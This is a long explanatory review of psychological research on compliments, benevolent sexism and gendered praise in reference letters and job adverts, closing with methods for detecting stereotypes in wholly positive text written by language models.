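Few experiments have tested the effects of ordinary compliments. Psychologists have mostly exposed women to staged kindness from a recruiter, or to flattering claims about women in general, and then measured how they felt or how well they did on a test. The findings may not apply to ordinary compliments, because a woman might shrug off "you look nice" and still be unsettled by a man who assumes she will need help.

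### Kindness at a job interview

The best-known experiments, from the University of Liège in Belgium, are the four in *Insidious dangers of benevolent sexism* (Dardenne, Dumont and Bollier, 2007). In a mock job selection, a male recruiter made either hostile remarks about women or benevolent ones, such as offering help the applicant hadn't asked for. The women then took tests of problem solving and reading span, which involves remembering words while reading sentences. They did worse after the benevolent remarks than after the hostile ones.

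In the first two experiments, the drop in performance didn't depend on whether the women thought the recruiter was sexist, how pleasant they found the situation or how motivated they were. In the third, remarks that credited women with fine qualities that men lack also lowered performance. These remarks were the closest to compliments, and their effect suggests that the offer of help wasn't the only cause of the drop.

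In the fourth experiment, benevolent remarks led women to have more intrusive thoughts about whether they were competent, and these thoughts statistically accounted for the whole drop in performance. People can hold only a little information in mind at once, and worrying uses up some of that capacity. A woman who hears a recruiter say that women are useless can put it down to his rudeness, but if he kindly offers help, she may wonder why he thinks she needs it.

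Statistics alone can't show that the thoughts came before the poor performance, because a woman who feels a test going badly will also start to doubt herself. Research on stereotype threat, the worry that one will confirm a bad stereotype about one's group, has the same problem. *Twenty Years of Stereotype Threat Research* describes an experiment in which women wrote down their thoughts during a difficult maths test. Those who believed the test measured sex differences had more negative thoughts and lower scores. But later preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a plan before collecting data, have found no effect of stereotype threat. One of these studies tested Dutch schoolgirls in maths.

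*Be Too Kind to a Woman, She'll Feel Incompetent* (Dumont, Sarlet and Dardenne, 2010) adds some support for the Liège results. In its experiment, benevolent comments shifted women's views of themselves, and the memories they recalled, towards incompetence. But the experiment had only 45 participants, and two of the three researchers had also worked on the 2007 paper. More independent evidence comes from a 2005 study by Theresa Vescio and colleagues, which Kahalon, Shnabel and Becker (2018) describe in *Don't Bother Your Pretty Little Head*. Women whose male boss gave them plenty of praise but few valued resources did worse on quantitative and analytical problems than women who didn't get the praise.

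That is a different situation from a job interview, so it supports the general idea but doesn't replicate the experiment. A large preregistered replication by researchers outside Liège would be more convincing, but there doesn't seem to be one yet.

### Compliments on looks

Kahalon and colleagues tested compliments more directly. In their first experiment, 88 female students in Israel each wrote about a time when a man had complimented their looks, a time when a man had complimented their competence, or a nice view. The man could not be a romantic partner. The women then had 15 minutes to answer 19 hard multiple-choice maths questions.

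The researchers had measured self-objectification beforehand, meaning the habit of viewing one's own body as an observer would. The women ranked ten attributes by importance to their physical self-image. Five were visible, such as weight, and five were not, such as health.

Among women high in self-objectification, those who wrote about a compliment on their looks got 1.85 fewer questions right on average than those who wrote about a view. Women low in self-objectification showed no significant difference. The researchers conclude that compliments on looks, but not on competence, impaired performance.

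The evidence that compliments on looks and competence have different effects is weaker than it sounds. Women with average self-objectification answered an estimated 0.78 fewer questions correctly after a compliment on looks and 0.74 fewer after one on competence, and neither drop was statistically significant. The test was also too hard. The women who wrote about a view averaged 3.25 correct answers, while guessing at every question would yield nearly four on average if each had five options, like the example in the paper.

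The second experiment was better designed. Seventy-three women and 75 men submitted a CV with a photograph, and about a week later they read feedback from a supposed careers counsellor of the other sex. For half of them, the feedback included a sentence saying they looked very presentable and that this was an advantage in the job market. All the participants then rated their mood and took the same maths test, with 30 minutes instead of 15.

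| Average | With the compliment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women's maths score (out of 19) | 10.90 | 12.50 |
| Men's maths score (out of 19) | 11.70 | 11.97 |
| Women's mood (1 to 5) | 4.04 | 3.89 |
| Men's mood (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.99 |

The women who received the compliment got 1.6 fewer questions right, a difference of about half a standard deviation. If the women were split evenly between the two groups, the true loss could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 3 questions. The loss didn't depend on self-objectification this time, so the experiment didn't replicate the main pattern from the first one.

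Kahalon and colleagues conclude that the compliment impaired men too, because they found no significant difference between its effects on the two sexes. But an experiment of this size could easily miss such a difference, and the men's scores dropped by only about a quarter of a question. The results are consistent with an effect on both sexes or on women only.

Kahalon and colleagues think that compliments on looks draw attention away from the task and towards one's appearance. They acknowledge that a compliment might instead remind a woman of her sex, and so of the stereotype that women are bad at maths. Their main argument against this explanation is that men, who face no such stereotype, also did worse. That argument fails if the compliments didn't really affect men.

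Other experiments on compliments have also had conflicting results. In one with 213 girls aged about 14, those who received praise for their skin did worse on a test of attention than those who received praise for their character or no praise. But in a 2008 experiment by Tiggemann and Boundy, described by Kahalon and colleagues, a woman told some participants that she liked their top, and the remark had no effect on logical reasoning or spatial orientation. Kahalon and colleagues suspect that another woman's praise for clothing was too weak to have an effect. The experiment was also small, with 96 women in eight groups.

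### Does thinking about looks use up attention?

The strongest evidence against the attention explanation comes from an experiment that didn't involve compliments. In *Brains over beauty*, a preregistered study, Zola and Engeln (2023) recruited 407 women and analysed data from 376. The women solved 20 arithmetic problems in their heads. One group was filmed from the neck down while they worked, a second was filmed the same way and believed that men in a dating study would later judge the videos, and a third wasn't filmed.

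Being filmed made the women think more about their appearance. On a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 2.72 with the camera and 2.80 when they expected men to watch, compared with 2.25 without a camera. But they solved the problems just as well and weren't significantly slower. Their average scores, in the same order, were 16.35, 16.44 and 16.29 out of 20, and the groups were large enough to make a drop of even one question unlikely.

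Zola and Engeln chose a task that relies on attention and needs no advanced maths, so it should show a loss of attention if there is one. Defenders of the attention explanation could still reply that the sums were too easy, since most women got most of them right and a distraction may do harm only when a task takes all of someone's concentration. Being filmed also differs from being praised, because it doesn't leave a woman wondering why a careers counsellor commented on her face when he was supposed to be reading her CV.

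Zola and Engeln also reviewed eleven earlier experiments on this question and judged that eight were probably much too small to detect the effects they tested. In some of the experiments, women did maths in a swimsuit, and in others a man stared at them. Winn and Cornelius had already found the research too varied to combine into a single estimate in *Self-Objectification and Cognitive Performance* (2020).

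### Do compliments on looks feel good?

*Don't Bother Your Pretty Little Head* found that a compliment on looks improved mood only among participants high in self-objectification for their sex, whose mood rose by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Mood didn't change significantly among those low in self-objectification, and the averages across all participants were almost identical (3.97 with the compliment and 3.94 without). The paper is often summed up as finding that compliments on looks improve mood but impair performance, which leaves out this difference between the groups.

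An earlier experiment fits this pattern. In *Self-objectification and compliment type*, Fea and Brannon (2006) gave 185 female students mock interviews and found that compliments reduced bad moods among women high in self-objectification. Compliments on character and compliments on looks both had this effect, so the women may simply have enjoyed hearing something nice.

However, in the more recent study *The Impact of Appearance Compliments on Women’s Mood and Self-Objectification*, Navrange and Engeln (2024) asked 219 female students to recall either a compliment from a man or a nice view. Women who wrote about a compliment on their looks felt more anger and disgust.

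The different methods could explain the disagreement. A careers counsellor's remark that someone looks presentable is mild and polite, whereas women asked to recall a man's comment on their looks may remember something a stranger shouted in the street. Two women in the same group may also recall very different experiences.

The setting and the speaker probably matter a lot too. In *Appearance comments presented as compliments at work*, Kahalon, Becker and Shnabel (2022) asked 678 people to imagine receiving comments on their looks. Women found the comments less appropriate than men did, especially if they were sexualised. Women also expected sexualised comments to make them seem less warm, while men expected them to make them seem more competent. A man who compliments a female colleague's body because he would enjoy the same remark may therefore misjudge how she will take it.

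### Being treated as one of a group

In *When Compliments Fail to Flatter* (2013), Siy and Cheryan reported five studies of how Americans respond when someone credits their group with a good quality. Asian Americans who heard that Asians are good at maths, and women who heard a flattering stereotype such as "women are nurturing", liked the speaker less and felt worse than people who heard no stereotype.

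Recipients seemed to dislike such compliments mainly because they felt lumped together with everyone else in their group. A woman who has spent years learning to calm frightened patients may want credit for the skill, but "women are so nurturing" implies that she has it because she is a woman.

If this explanation is right, the remark should bother people less when they see themselves mainly as members of a group. Siy and Cheryan tested this by comparing cultures and by prompting people to think of themselves as individuals or as group members. Those who saw themselves as separate individuals reacted more negatively. The effect may therefore be weaker in countries where people put less value on standing out.

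Siy and Cheryan's 2016 paper gives a second reason for the irritation. Women who heard a man state a positive stereotype about women were more likely to think that he held negative ones too, much as people who hear "smart for a girl" draw conclusions about the speaker. Their guess is reasonable on average, since benevolent and hostile sexism tend to go together.

These results are compatible with the research in which women liked benevolent men. A woman can easily like a man who carries her boxes, which he does for her in particular, and still be irritated when a man tells her that women are nurturing, which he could say to any other woman.

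Czopp, Kay and Cheryan's review *Positive Stereotypes Are Pervasive and Powerful* (2015) argues that favourable stereotypes can also steer people towards the roles they seem to suit, and make inequality between groups look fair. If everyone tells a girl she is wonderful with children, she may think of teaching before engineering. The suggestion is plausible, but an hour-long experiment can't test it. Researchers would have to follow children for years and separate the effects of praise from those of talent and interest.

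Positive stereotypes can also raise performance. In a 1999 experiment by Margaret Shih and colleagues, Asian American women did better on a maths test after answering questions that subtly reminded them of being Asian. In a 2000 experiment, Sapna Cheryan and Galen Bodenhausen made the stereotype and other people's high expectations more obvious, and Asian American women did worse. Both experiments were small, so together they only weakly suggest that praise does more harm when it comes with an expectation to live up to.

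### Ambition

If benevolent remarks make women doubt their competence, they might also make them less inclined to picture themselves in charge. Fedi and Rollero (2016), in *If Stigmatized, Self-Esteem Is not Enough*, tested this on 178 women in Italy, most of them employed, with an average age of 43. The women read what they believed was a summary of research on public opinion. One version said people think women are purer than men and should be cherished and protected. Another contained hostile beliefs, and a comparison version described men and women as similar. The women then rated, from 1 to 7, their chances of becoming a company's chief executive.

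Neither sexist version lowered women's ratings of their own chances. Women who identified strongly with other women rated their chances higher after reading either one, while the other women's ratings hardly changed. Fedi and Rollero suggest that the highly identified women were pushing back against an unfair limit, a response psychologists call reactance. They don't seem to have done so consciously, because they rated the people who held the sexist opinions as no more prejudiced than the people in the comparison version.

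This is some evidence against the idea that flattery makes women less ambitious, but it isn't strong. Fedi and Rollero report the rise among highly identified women as significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic gives a probability of about 6%. The comparison version also wasn't neutral. It claimed that both sexes exaggerate their problems at work, take offence too easily and try to control others, which might have made leadership less appealing to some women.

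The result also seems to conflict with the Liège experiments, where identifying with other women protected participants from the effects of hostile sexism but not from those of benevolent sexism. The two teams measured different things, though. A woman can feel defiant when asked whether she could run a company and still lose concentration during a test.

### Willingness to protest

In *Yet another dark side of chivalry*, Becker and Wright (2011) studied how sexism affects women's willingness to take collective action, which means acting with others to improve their group's position, for example by signing a petition. In two experiments, with 99 and 92 participants, exposure to benevolent sexism made women less willing to take part, while exposure to hostile sexism made them more willing.

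Becker and Wright attributed part of this to the women's beliefs afterwards. Those who had encountered benevolent sexism saw more advantages in being a woman and were more inclined to think that society treats the sexes fairly. These findings are a better fit than any of the test-score results for the theory that flattery helps keep women in subordinate roles, because women who see privileges in being a woman have less reason to protest.

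However, a closely related claim has failed to replicate. A 2013 paper by Rachel Calogero reported that women who view their own bodies as objects take less part in collective action because they are more accepting of current gender relations. *Two Preregistered Direct Replications of "Objects Don't Object"* found evidence against this, and three earlier studies had failed to find the link between self-objectification and accepting those relations. These failures don't refute Becker and Wright, who exposed women to sexist statements rather than relying on how women see their bodies. But both claims hold that women who think the system is fair are less likely to protest, and the original evidence for both came from fairly small samples.

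### Boys who comment on girls' bodies

A recent survey is relevant to some arguments about harmful compliments, but it covers the people who give them rather than those who receive them. Rodríguez-Castro, Martínez-Román and Lameiras-Fernández (2025), in *The Dark Side of Boys' Compliments to Girls*, recruited 498 Spanish boys aged 14 to 18 and analysed answers from 316 who were heterosexual and had been in a relationship. The boys reported how often they commented on women's bodies and answered questions about sexism and their online behaviour towards girlfriends.

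Boys who commented more often scored higher for benevolent sexism (a correlation of 0.47) and hostile sexism (0.29). Commenting correlated most strongly (0.73) with controlling a girlfriend online, for example by setting up a fake account to monitor her. In an analysis that included the main factors together, online control still predicted comments, but neither form of sexism did.

The survey can't show what the comments do to girls, because it included no girls. It also can't show that commenting on bodies leads boys to control their girlfriends, since some third factor, such as a boy's friends, could encourage both. The question was also about comments on women's bodies, which includes many remarks that aren't compliments and leaves out compliments on other things, such as a girl's performance in a play.

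Some of the correlations may also be inflated. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), boys aged 14 to 16 averaged 3.14 for online control, which is surprisingly high for behaviour like setting up fake accounts. Boys who clicked through a paid online survey without reading carefully could produce both high averages and strong correlations. Encouragingly, most boys agreed they would stop if a woman told them that their comments made her uncomfortable.

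### Which effects hold up best?

Compliments on looks make women think about how they look. This effect is mild, but it is the best supported. In a pilot study, Kahalon and colleagues used a five-point scale to measure how much 50 women were monitoring their appearance. The women averaged 2.73 after recalling a compliment on their looks, 1.95 after recalling one on their competence and 1.62 after recalling a view. A similar increase appeared in Navrange and Engeln's larger sample and in the experiment that praised girls' skin. It is much less certain that this lowers women's test scores.

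The drop in performance after benevolent treatment has better support than the drop after compliments on looks. It appeared in all four Liège experiments, and the 2005 study of the patronising boss is consistent with this. Irritation at positive stereotypes is about as well supported, because it appeared among both women and Asian Americans, though again mostly in one team's work. The evidence on protest comes from fewer experiments, while the evidence on ambition contradicts the thesis.

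The size of all these effects is uncertain because small experiments tend to overestimate effects. With 36 people in each of two groups, a difference has to exceed about 0.47 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, every significant result in the expected direction would be more than twice that size. Journals have usually preferred significant results, so experiments that found no significant effect may not have been published.

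Most participants were also students who heard one remark from a stranger and took a test within the hour. Kahalon and colleagues point out that women receive compliments on their looks far more often than men do, so small losses could add up over a career. The losses could also fade as women get used to such remarks. To find out, researchers would need to record the compliments people receive over several months and see whether their work gets worse on the days they receive them.

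## Does warm praise hurt women in reference letters and job adverts?

A woman who receives a compliment at work can at least hear it and decide what to make of it. Reference letters praise her to someone else, usually in confidence, and the reader may decide whether she gets a job. The idea that this praise holds women back combines three claims:

- Referees describe women and men differently.
- Readers think less of candidates who get the kind of praise that women tend to get.
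- Women have worse careers as a result.

Each claim could be true without the next. News reports often treat them as one, as in *Recommendation letters could cost women jobs, promotions* (2010), on the science news site Phys.org. The researchers it described had studied the wording of letters and how readers rated them, but had no data on anyone's career.

### Letters for medical faculty

In *Exploring the color of glass*, Trix and Psenka (2003) analysed 312 reference letters for people hired by a large American medical school between 1992 and 1995. About 85% of the referees were men. One referee called a psychiatrist "knowledgeable, pleasant, and easy to get along with" and recommended her without hesitation, but gave no details of her work. The letter resembles Grice's example about the philosophy student, except that this referee seems to have meant well.

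The researchers counted letters that left out something essential in this way. They also counted "grindstone" words, such as "hardworking" and "thorough", and "doubt raisers", remarks that might make a reader hesitate. These include criticism, faint praise and irrelevant details, such as a woman's friendship with the referee's wife.

| Letters that | For women (89) | For men (222) |
|---|---|---|
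| Praised compassion or good relations with patients and staff | 16% | 4% |
| Mentioned an accomplishment or achievement | 3% | 13% |
| Used grindstone words | 34% | 23% |
| Used superlatives such as "outstanding" | 63% | 58% |
| Contained a doubt raiser | 24% | 12% |
| Left out something essential | 15% | 6% |

About the same share of letters for men and women contained superlatives, but those that did averaged 2.0 superlatives for men and 1.5 for women. About half the letters for each sex mentioned research. Of those, 62% of the letters for men mentioned it more than once, compared with 35% of the letters for women.

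These differences are less certain than they look. Each person had about three letters, so the 89 letters describe only about 30 women. Even if every letter counted as separate evidence, chance alone would produce a gap in grindstone words this large about one time in twenty. Trix and Psenka also couldn't tell whether the men had done more research than the women. Everyone in the collection got the job, so the letters can't show that weak praise kept anyone from being hired.

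### Counting the warm words

*Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and Martin, 2009) did more to separate the referees' wording from the candidates' records. It examined 624 letters for 194 applicants for junior posts in an American psychology department, including those who were turned down, and took account of their publications, honours, teaching experience and years of training.

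Software counted communal adjectives, such as "caring" and "warm", and agentic ones, such as "confident" and "ambitious". Women got more communal adjectives and men got more agentic ones, each by roughly a third of a standard deviation. A broader agentic measure, which counted words about thinking, action and achievement, showed no gender difference.

Communal adjectives made up only 0.69% of the average letter, or three or four words in a letter of 500, so one extra "kind" could noticeably change a letter's score. The software also counted "caring" the same way whether it described the applicant or a colleague. Madera and colleagues acknowledge that the women may really have been warmer than the men, or that referees may have thought warmth worth mentioning only for women.

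### Do other letters show the same gap?

The evidence from medicine is mixed but leans the same way. *Gender bias in reference letters for residency and academic medicine* (Khan, Kirubarajan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 studies covering 12,738 letters. Eleven of the studies compared gendered adjectives, and seven of those found a significant difference. In six of the seven, letters used more communal words for women and more agentic words for men.

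The review covered research published up to July 2020, and some later studies have found little difference between women's and men's letters. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation*, a study of 431 letters for trainee neurologists, found no significant gender differences in its main analysis. In *Evaluation of gender bias in psychiatry residency letters of recommendation*, software sorted the words of 1,739 letters from 2023–24 into 96 categories, and only two stood out, references to females and references to males. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation for computer science* describes a study of 735 applicants to train as radiologists at Duke University that found the opposite pattern, with the women's letters more agentic than the men's.

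*Novel Measures Reveal Subtle Gender Bias in Academic Job Recommendations* (Bernstein, Macy and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,161 letters from experimental particle physics, where women earn only about 13% of doctorates, with 1,045 from psychology and sociology, where most new PhDs are women. Standard word lists showed no gender gap in communal words, agentic words or superlatives in either set of letters, even though physics seems a likely place to find bias. Male physicists used more grindstone words about women, but also fewer negative words.

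The researchers then searched for individual words of praise that referees used more for one sex. In physics, nine of the eleven words were used more for men, including "creative", "innovative" and "talented". In social science, twelve of the sixteen were used more for women. One exception in physics was "brilliant", which appeared in 8.6% of letters about women and 3.4% of letters about men. That is the opposite of what we would expect from the stereotype, but only about 17 letters about women used the word.

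This search can find differences that would be lost when averaging over a long word list. But the researchers picked words because they differed by gender, and among thousands of words, some will differ by chance. The opposite directions of the gender differences in the two fields are more informative than any single word.

Economists have the largest collections of letters. *Gender Differences in Reference Letters* (Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda, 2022) analysed almost 12,000 letters for about 3,700 people who applied to a British economics department. It focused on the final 200 words, where referees usually sum up. Women's letters had more "grindstone" words, which emphasise hard work, but the gap in the main analysis was only about 0.06 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman's letter would put more weight on hard work than a randomly chosen man's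 about 52% of the time. The study found no significant gap in superlatives.

Software picked out the words most useful for guessing a candidate's sex. "Nice" and "pleasant person" pointed to women, while "creative" and "thinker" pointed to men. But "driven" and "determined" also pointed to women, and those words don't fit the stereotype of a gentle helper.

*Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024) examined 6,366 letters to an American policy institution and found a similar excess of grindstone words in letters for women, but no significant gap in superlatives. Referees were 8–15% less likely to recommend women to a top department. Much of that gap arose because women more often had female referees, who were less likely to recommend any student to a top department.

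A broader review by Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams concluded that women are now as likely as men to get strong letters. This conclusion is based on data from 2000 to 2020, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review, *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science*. Ceci and Williams also worked on the physics study, so the review and that study are not fully independent. Letters for women and men can also be equally strong but praise different things.

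Referees probably do describe women and men somewhat differently, but the gap is smaller and less consistent than the early studies suggest. In the economics letters, the clearest difference is in praise for hard work, which is neither communal nor especially warm.

### Do readers mark candidates down for warmth?

Madera and colleagues also tested how readers respond. They removed the names from their letters, replaced each pronoun with "he/she" or similar, and shared the letters among six psychology professors. Each professor read 125 letters and rated how hireable the applicants seemed, from 1 to 9.

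Applicants whose letters used more communal language got lower ratings (a standardised coefficient of −0.28). Agentic words made no significant difference, which gives little support to the common advice to replace "kind" with "ambitious". The professors also rated the women about as hireable as the men.

That last result seems odd if women got more warm words and warm words lowered ratings, but the combined effect may have been too small to detect. In the researchers' model, the link between sex and communal wording was 0.28 and the link between communal wording and ratings was 0.26. Multiplying them gives an effect of only about 0.07. The women's letters may also have had other strengths that made up for the warm wording.

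Warmth may not have caused the lower ratings, because the researchers measured communal words as a share of the letter. If a referee uses three warm words in a 300-word letter, the share is 1%. Adding 300 words about the applicant's experiments lowers it to 0.5%, though the letter is just as warm. The professors may instead have disliked letters that said little about research, in which case removing "kind" wouldn't have helped.

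An experiment could settle this by giving some readers a strong letter and others the same letter with an added sentence about the candidate's kindness. The closest available evidence concerns doubt raisers. *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* tested how such remarks affect readers by having 305 professors evaluate letters. According to *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women faculty of color, a single doubt raiser in an otherwise positive letter, such as a sentence calling the candidate "very solid" but unlikely to become a superstar, lowered ratings of the candidate's competence.

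So there is reasonable evidence that faint praise hurts a candidate, and much less that warm praise does.

### Do careers suffer?

Very few researchers have checked whether the candidates described in reference letters succeeded in their applications. Of the 16 medical studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only one did. It found that men were more likely to get a training post, but that alone doesn't show that the wording of the letters was the reason.

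The economists have better data because they could look up where candidates went. Hirtle and Kovner found that candidates with longer letters, or with a recommendation to a top department, were more likely to get their first job at a top-20 department and published more in leading journals. Candidates whose letters had a higher share of grindstone words published less in those journals. Hirtle and Kovner also describe a study by Baltrunaite and colleagues, which found that differences in the language of men's and women's letters at two Italian institutions harmed later careers.

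These links are hard to interpret because letters are supposed to predict success. A referee who thinks a student's best quality is diligence may be right, and the student might then publish less no matter what the letter says.

One result is harder to explain this way. Eberhardt and colleagues found that candidates whose letters emphasised hard work got less prestigious academic jobs, but only if they were women. If "hardworking" simply meant "not brilliant", it should have predicted worse jobs for men too. Employers may read the word differently when it describes a woman, or referees may use it differently. Either way, this result is the best reason to suspect that the wording itself does some harm, though it is about praise for effort rather than kindness.

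### Wording in job adverts

Job adverts describe an ideal candidate, and readers may decide that the description doesn't fit them. In *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (2011), Danielle Gaucher, Justin Friesen and Aaron Kay found that Canadian adverts for male-dominated jobs used more masculine words, such as "leader" and "competitive", than adverts for female-dominated jobs. Feminine words, such as "support" and "interpersonal", were about equally common in both.

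The researchers then wrote adverts that differed in wording and showed them to volunteers. Women found a job less appealing when its advert used more masculine wording, seemingly because they didn't expect to belong there rather than because they doubted their skills. So if the wording put women off, it was because of the agentic words rather than the warm ones.

Rating an invented advert is different from applying for a job. In *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (2023), Emilio Castilla and Hye Jin Rho studied real recruitment and also varied the wording of adverts in an experiment. They concluded that gendered language had a negligible practical effect on whether women applied.

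Both studies may be right. A volunteer who reads an invented advert must judge the job mostly by the wording, while someone looking for work also cares about the pay, the hours and the commute. A word like "competitive" might make a job slightly less attractive but change almost nobody's decision.

Changes to the substance of an advert seem to matter more than changes to its wording. In *Do Competitive Workplaces Deter Female Workers?* (2015), Jeffrey Flory, Andreas Leibbrandt and John List offered almost 9,000 American job seekers different pay schemes. Women were more likely than men to lose interest when pay depended on outperforming a colleague. An employer who deletes "competitive" from the advert but keeps that kind of pay scheme has probably kept what puts women off.

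### Does removing the words help?

Even if a selection committee hides a candidate's name and sex, the rest of the reference letter may reveal the candidate's sex. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, using 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. They replaced names with placeholders and changed male words, such as "he" and "father", to female equivalents. Then they trained three language models to guess each applicant's sex.

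The summary of their paper reports accuracy of up to 68%. Men were the subjects of 69% of the letters, so a program that guessed "male" every time would do slightly better. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure, because it averages the share of women's letters and the share of men's letters that a program gets right. Guessing "male" every time scores 50%, since it gets all the men's letters right and all the women's letters wrong.

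| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess "male" every time | 69% | 50% |
| DistilBERT, names and gendered terms neutralised | 63% | 57% |
| DistilBERT, telling words also removed | 60% | 56% |
| Llama 2, names and gendered terms neutralised | 61% | 56% |
| Llama 2, telling words also removed | 69% | 50% |

DistilBERT, the smallest of the three models, did best, but it could distinguish letters about women from letters about men only weakly. Of the letters it labelled as being about women, 41% were, compared with 31% of letters picked at random. Llama 2 reached its highest accuracy only once it was labelling almost every letter as being about a man.

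The researchers measured which words pushed the models towards each answer. "Delightful", "wonderful", "humanitarian" and "children" pointed to women, while "humble", "respectful", "military" and "combat" pointed to men. In a simple comparison of word frequencies, "warm" was about 26% more prominent in women's letters and "compassionate" about 13% more. But "outstanding" was also about 14% more prominent in women's letters, so referees weren't reserving the highest praise for men.

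The researchers then removed the ten most telling nouns, verbs and adjectives for each sex and trained the models again. DistilBERT's balanced accuracy fell by only about one percentage point and stayed above chance. The test used about 900 letters, so a drop that small could be luck. Some of the remaining clues, such as a hobby or medical specialty more common among women, may have nothing to do with stereotypes.

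Even if this method worked perfectly, deleting words can hide real achievements and leave broken sentences. "Combat" may appear because an applicant served in a war, and "humanitarian" because she ran a clinic in a refugee camp. Alexander and colleagues had no data on who got a place, so they couldn't test whether removing the words made selection fairer. A program's ability to guess an applicant's sex doesn't show that a human reader would notice the same clues or hold them against her.

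A smaller study, *Gender bias in academic medicine* (Burke, Heron and Hennessy, 2023), did compare scores with and without names. Reviewers in Ireland scored 101 applications to a training programme for junior doctors. Men's scores were 1.72% higher and women's 0.74% higher when reviewers knew the applicant's identity, but either difference could easily have been due to chance. The share of women among successful applicants rose after the programme began hiding names, but because the scores changed so little, the rise may have had another cause, such as stronger female applicants that year.

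Changing what referees have to write may work better than editing their letters afterwards. Emergency medicine in the United States uses a standard form with set questions and a word limit. *The Standardized Letter of Evaluation Narrative* found minimal gender differences in the comments on this form. The paper also describes a 2017 study of ear, nose and throat specialists that compared a standard form with traditional letters. Referees who used the form mentioned women's appearance less and called women "bright" more often, but they still described women as "team players" more often than they did men.

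## How are stereotypes found in generated text when every word is positive?

Generated text (text written by a language model) is easier to study than reference letters written by people. Human letters are confidential, and no two candidates have the same record, but researchers can have a model write a thousand letters, half about a man and half about a woman with identical achievements. Most generated text is polite, however, so researchers have to look for stereotypes in paragraphs that contain only praise.

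Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, give an example from two generated biographies of athletes. The man has finished marathons and triathlons and always pushes himself to the limit. The woman enjoys sharing her love of dance with students and helping them discover a passion for movement. Both descriptions are flattering and could fit a real athlete, but he competes and she helps other people, even though the model was given the same occupation for both.

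### Why sentiment and toxicity scores miss it

*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) lists sentiment and toxicity scoring among the usual ways of checking what a model writes. Toxicity software estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, insulting or threatening. Neither athlete's biography is any of those things, and a sentiment classifier labelled both positive. A developer relying on these scores would conclude that the model treats the sexes alike. Abramski and colleagues note that checks on a model's output tend to catch overt bias better than subtle bias.

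Sentiment scores can also mislead about which gender a bias favours. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) found that most of the models it tested wrote more positively about female characters, and it counts this as a bias in women's favour. But a model that described every woman as a gentle and devoted mother would get the same result. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025), positive traits shifted the stories of all but one model towards female characters, even when the traits were stereotypically male. The study compares this to the "women are wonderful" effect, in which people attribute more good qualities to women than to men.

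Regard, which scores how a text makes a group look to others, doesn't solve the problem of finding stereotypes when every word is positive either. Researchers still use it alongside sentiment. For example, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that university education was associated with scores about half a standard deviation higher on both measures. Both scores therefore respond to status, but neither would distinguish a professor praised for her discoveries from one praised for her kindness to students.

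### Counting words from a list

The simplest alternative is to count communal and agentic words from a list, as researchers have done with reference letters. The researchers choose the list before they see the results, so they can't pick whichever words happen to differ, and other teams can apply the same list to other texts.

The main weakness of word lists is that they leave out many relevant words. Neither athlete's biography contains a single word from the communal and agentic lists that Wan and Chang tried, so the two biographies don't differ by that measure. Ostrow and Lopez (2025) had the same problem in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, when they asked people and language models for words describing how society sees seven groups, including women, men and nonbinary people. A large psychological dictionary of words related to warmth and competence covered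 only 45% of the different words they collected.

Ostrow and Lopez classified the words missing from the dictionary with word embeddings, which place words with similar uses close together. They counted a word as warm if it was close enough to the average position of known warmth words, and did the same for competence. This method covers more words but requires a cut-off for closeness, so they chose the one that agreed best with the dictionary.

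A word list can also leave out part of a word's meaning. In the same study, the words for minority groups included "brave" and "resilient", which count towards competence. Ostrow and Lopez point out that these words also allude to a history of discrimination. Someone who calls a stranger resilient has assumed that the stranger has had a hard life, but a tally of competence words would record only the compliment.

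Lists are more useful in combination with other methods. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) examined messages that models had tailored to men or to women. The models used words such as "smart" and "effective" more often for men, and "warm", "beautiful" and "friendly" more often for women. The study then used embeddings to compare these words with lists of related terms. In all the models, the words for women were closer to lists about family and support, and the words for men were closer to lists about career and power. The lists helped the researchers interpret words they had already found in the messages.

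### Labelling whole sentences

"She finds great joy in helping others discover their own passion" is clearly communal, even if none of its words are on a word list. To recognise such sentences, Wan and Chang trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. They had GPT-3.5 write an agentic and a communal version of sentences from real biographies. Two native English speakers then labelled the results and discarded the ambiguous ones, which left 3,724 sentences.

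The trained classifier labeled about 92% of test sentences correctly, compared with 47% for matching words from lists and 52% for a sentiment classifier. The latter two methods did about as well as random guessing, since there were only two labels, in similar numbers. Word matching probably did badly because many of the sentences contained none of the listed words.

Wan and Chang compare groups by subtracting the percentage of communal sentences in a text from the percentage of agentic ones. A biography with seven agentic sentences and three communal ones scores 40. If men's biographies average 40 and women's average 20, the model describes men as more agentic, even if both sets are entirely positive.

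If the classifier's mistakes are random, they only make a real gap look somewhat smaller. For example, if it mislabels 8% of sentences of each kind, regardless of who they are about, a true gap of 10 percentage points between women's and men's agentic sentences will look like a gap of about 8. A classifier that had learned to treat "she" as a sign of communal language would be a bigger problem, because it would create a gap where there was none. Researchers can test for this by removing the gendered words and running the classifier again. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) includes a check of this kind because it used a language model to judge the texts, and the gendered words themselves might have affected the model's judgments.

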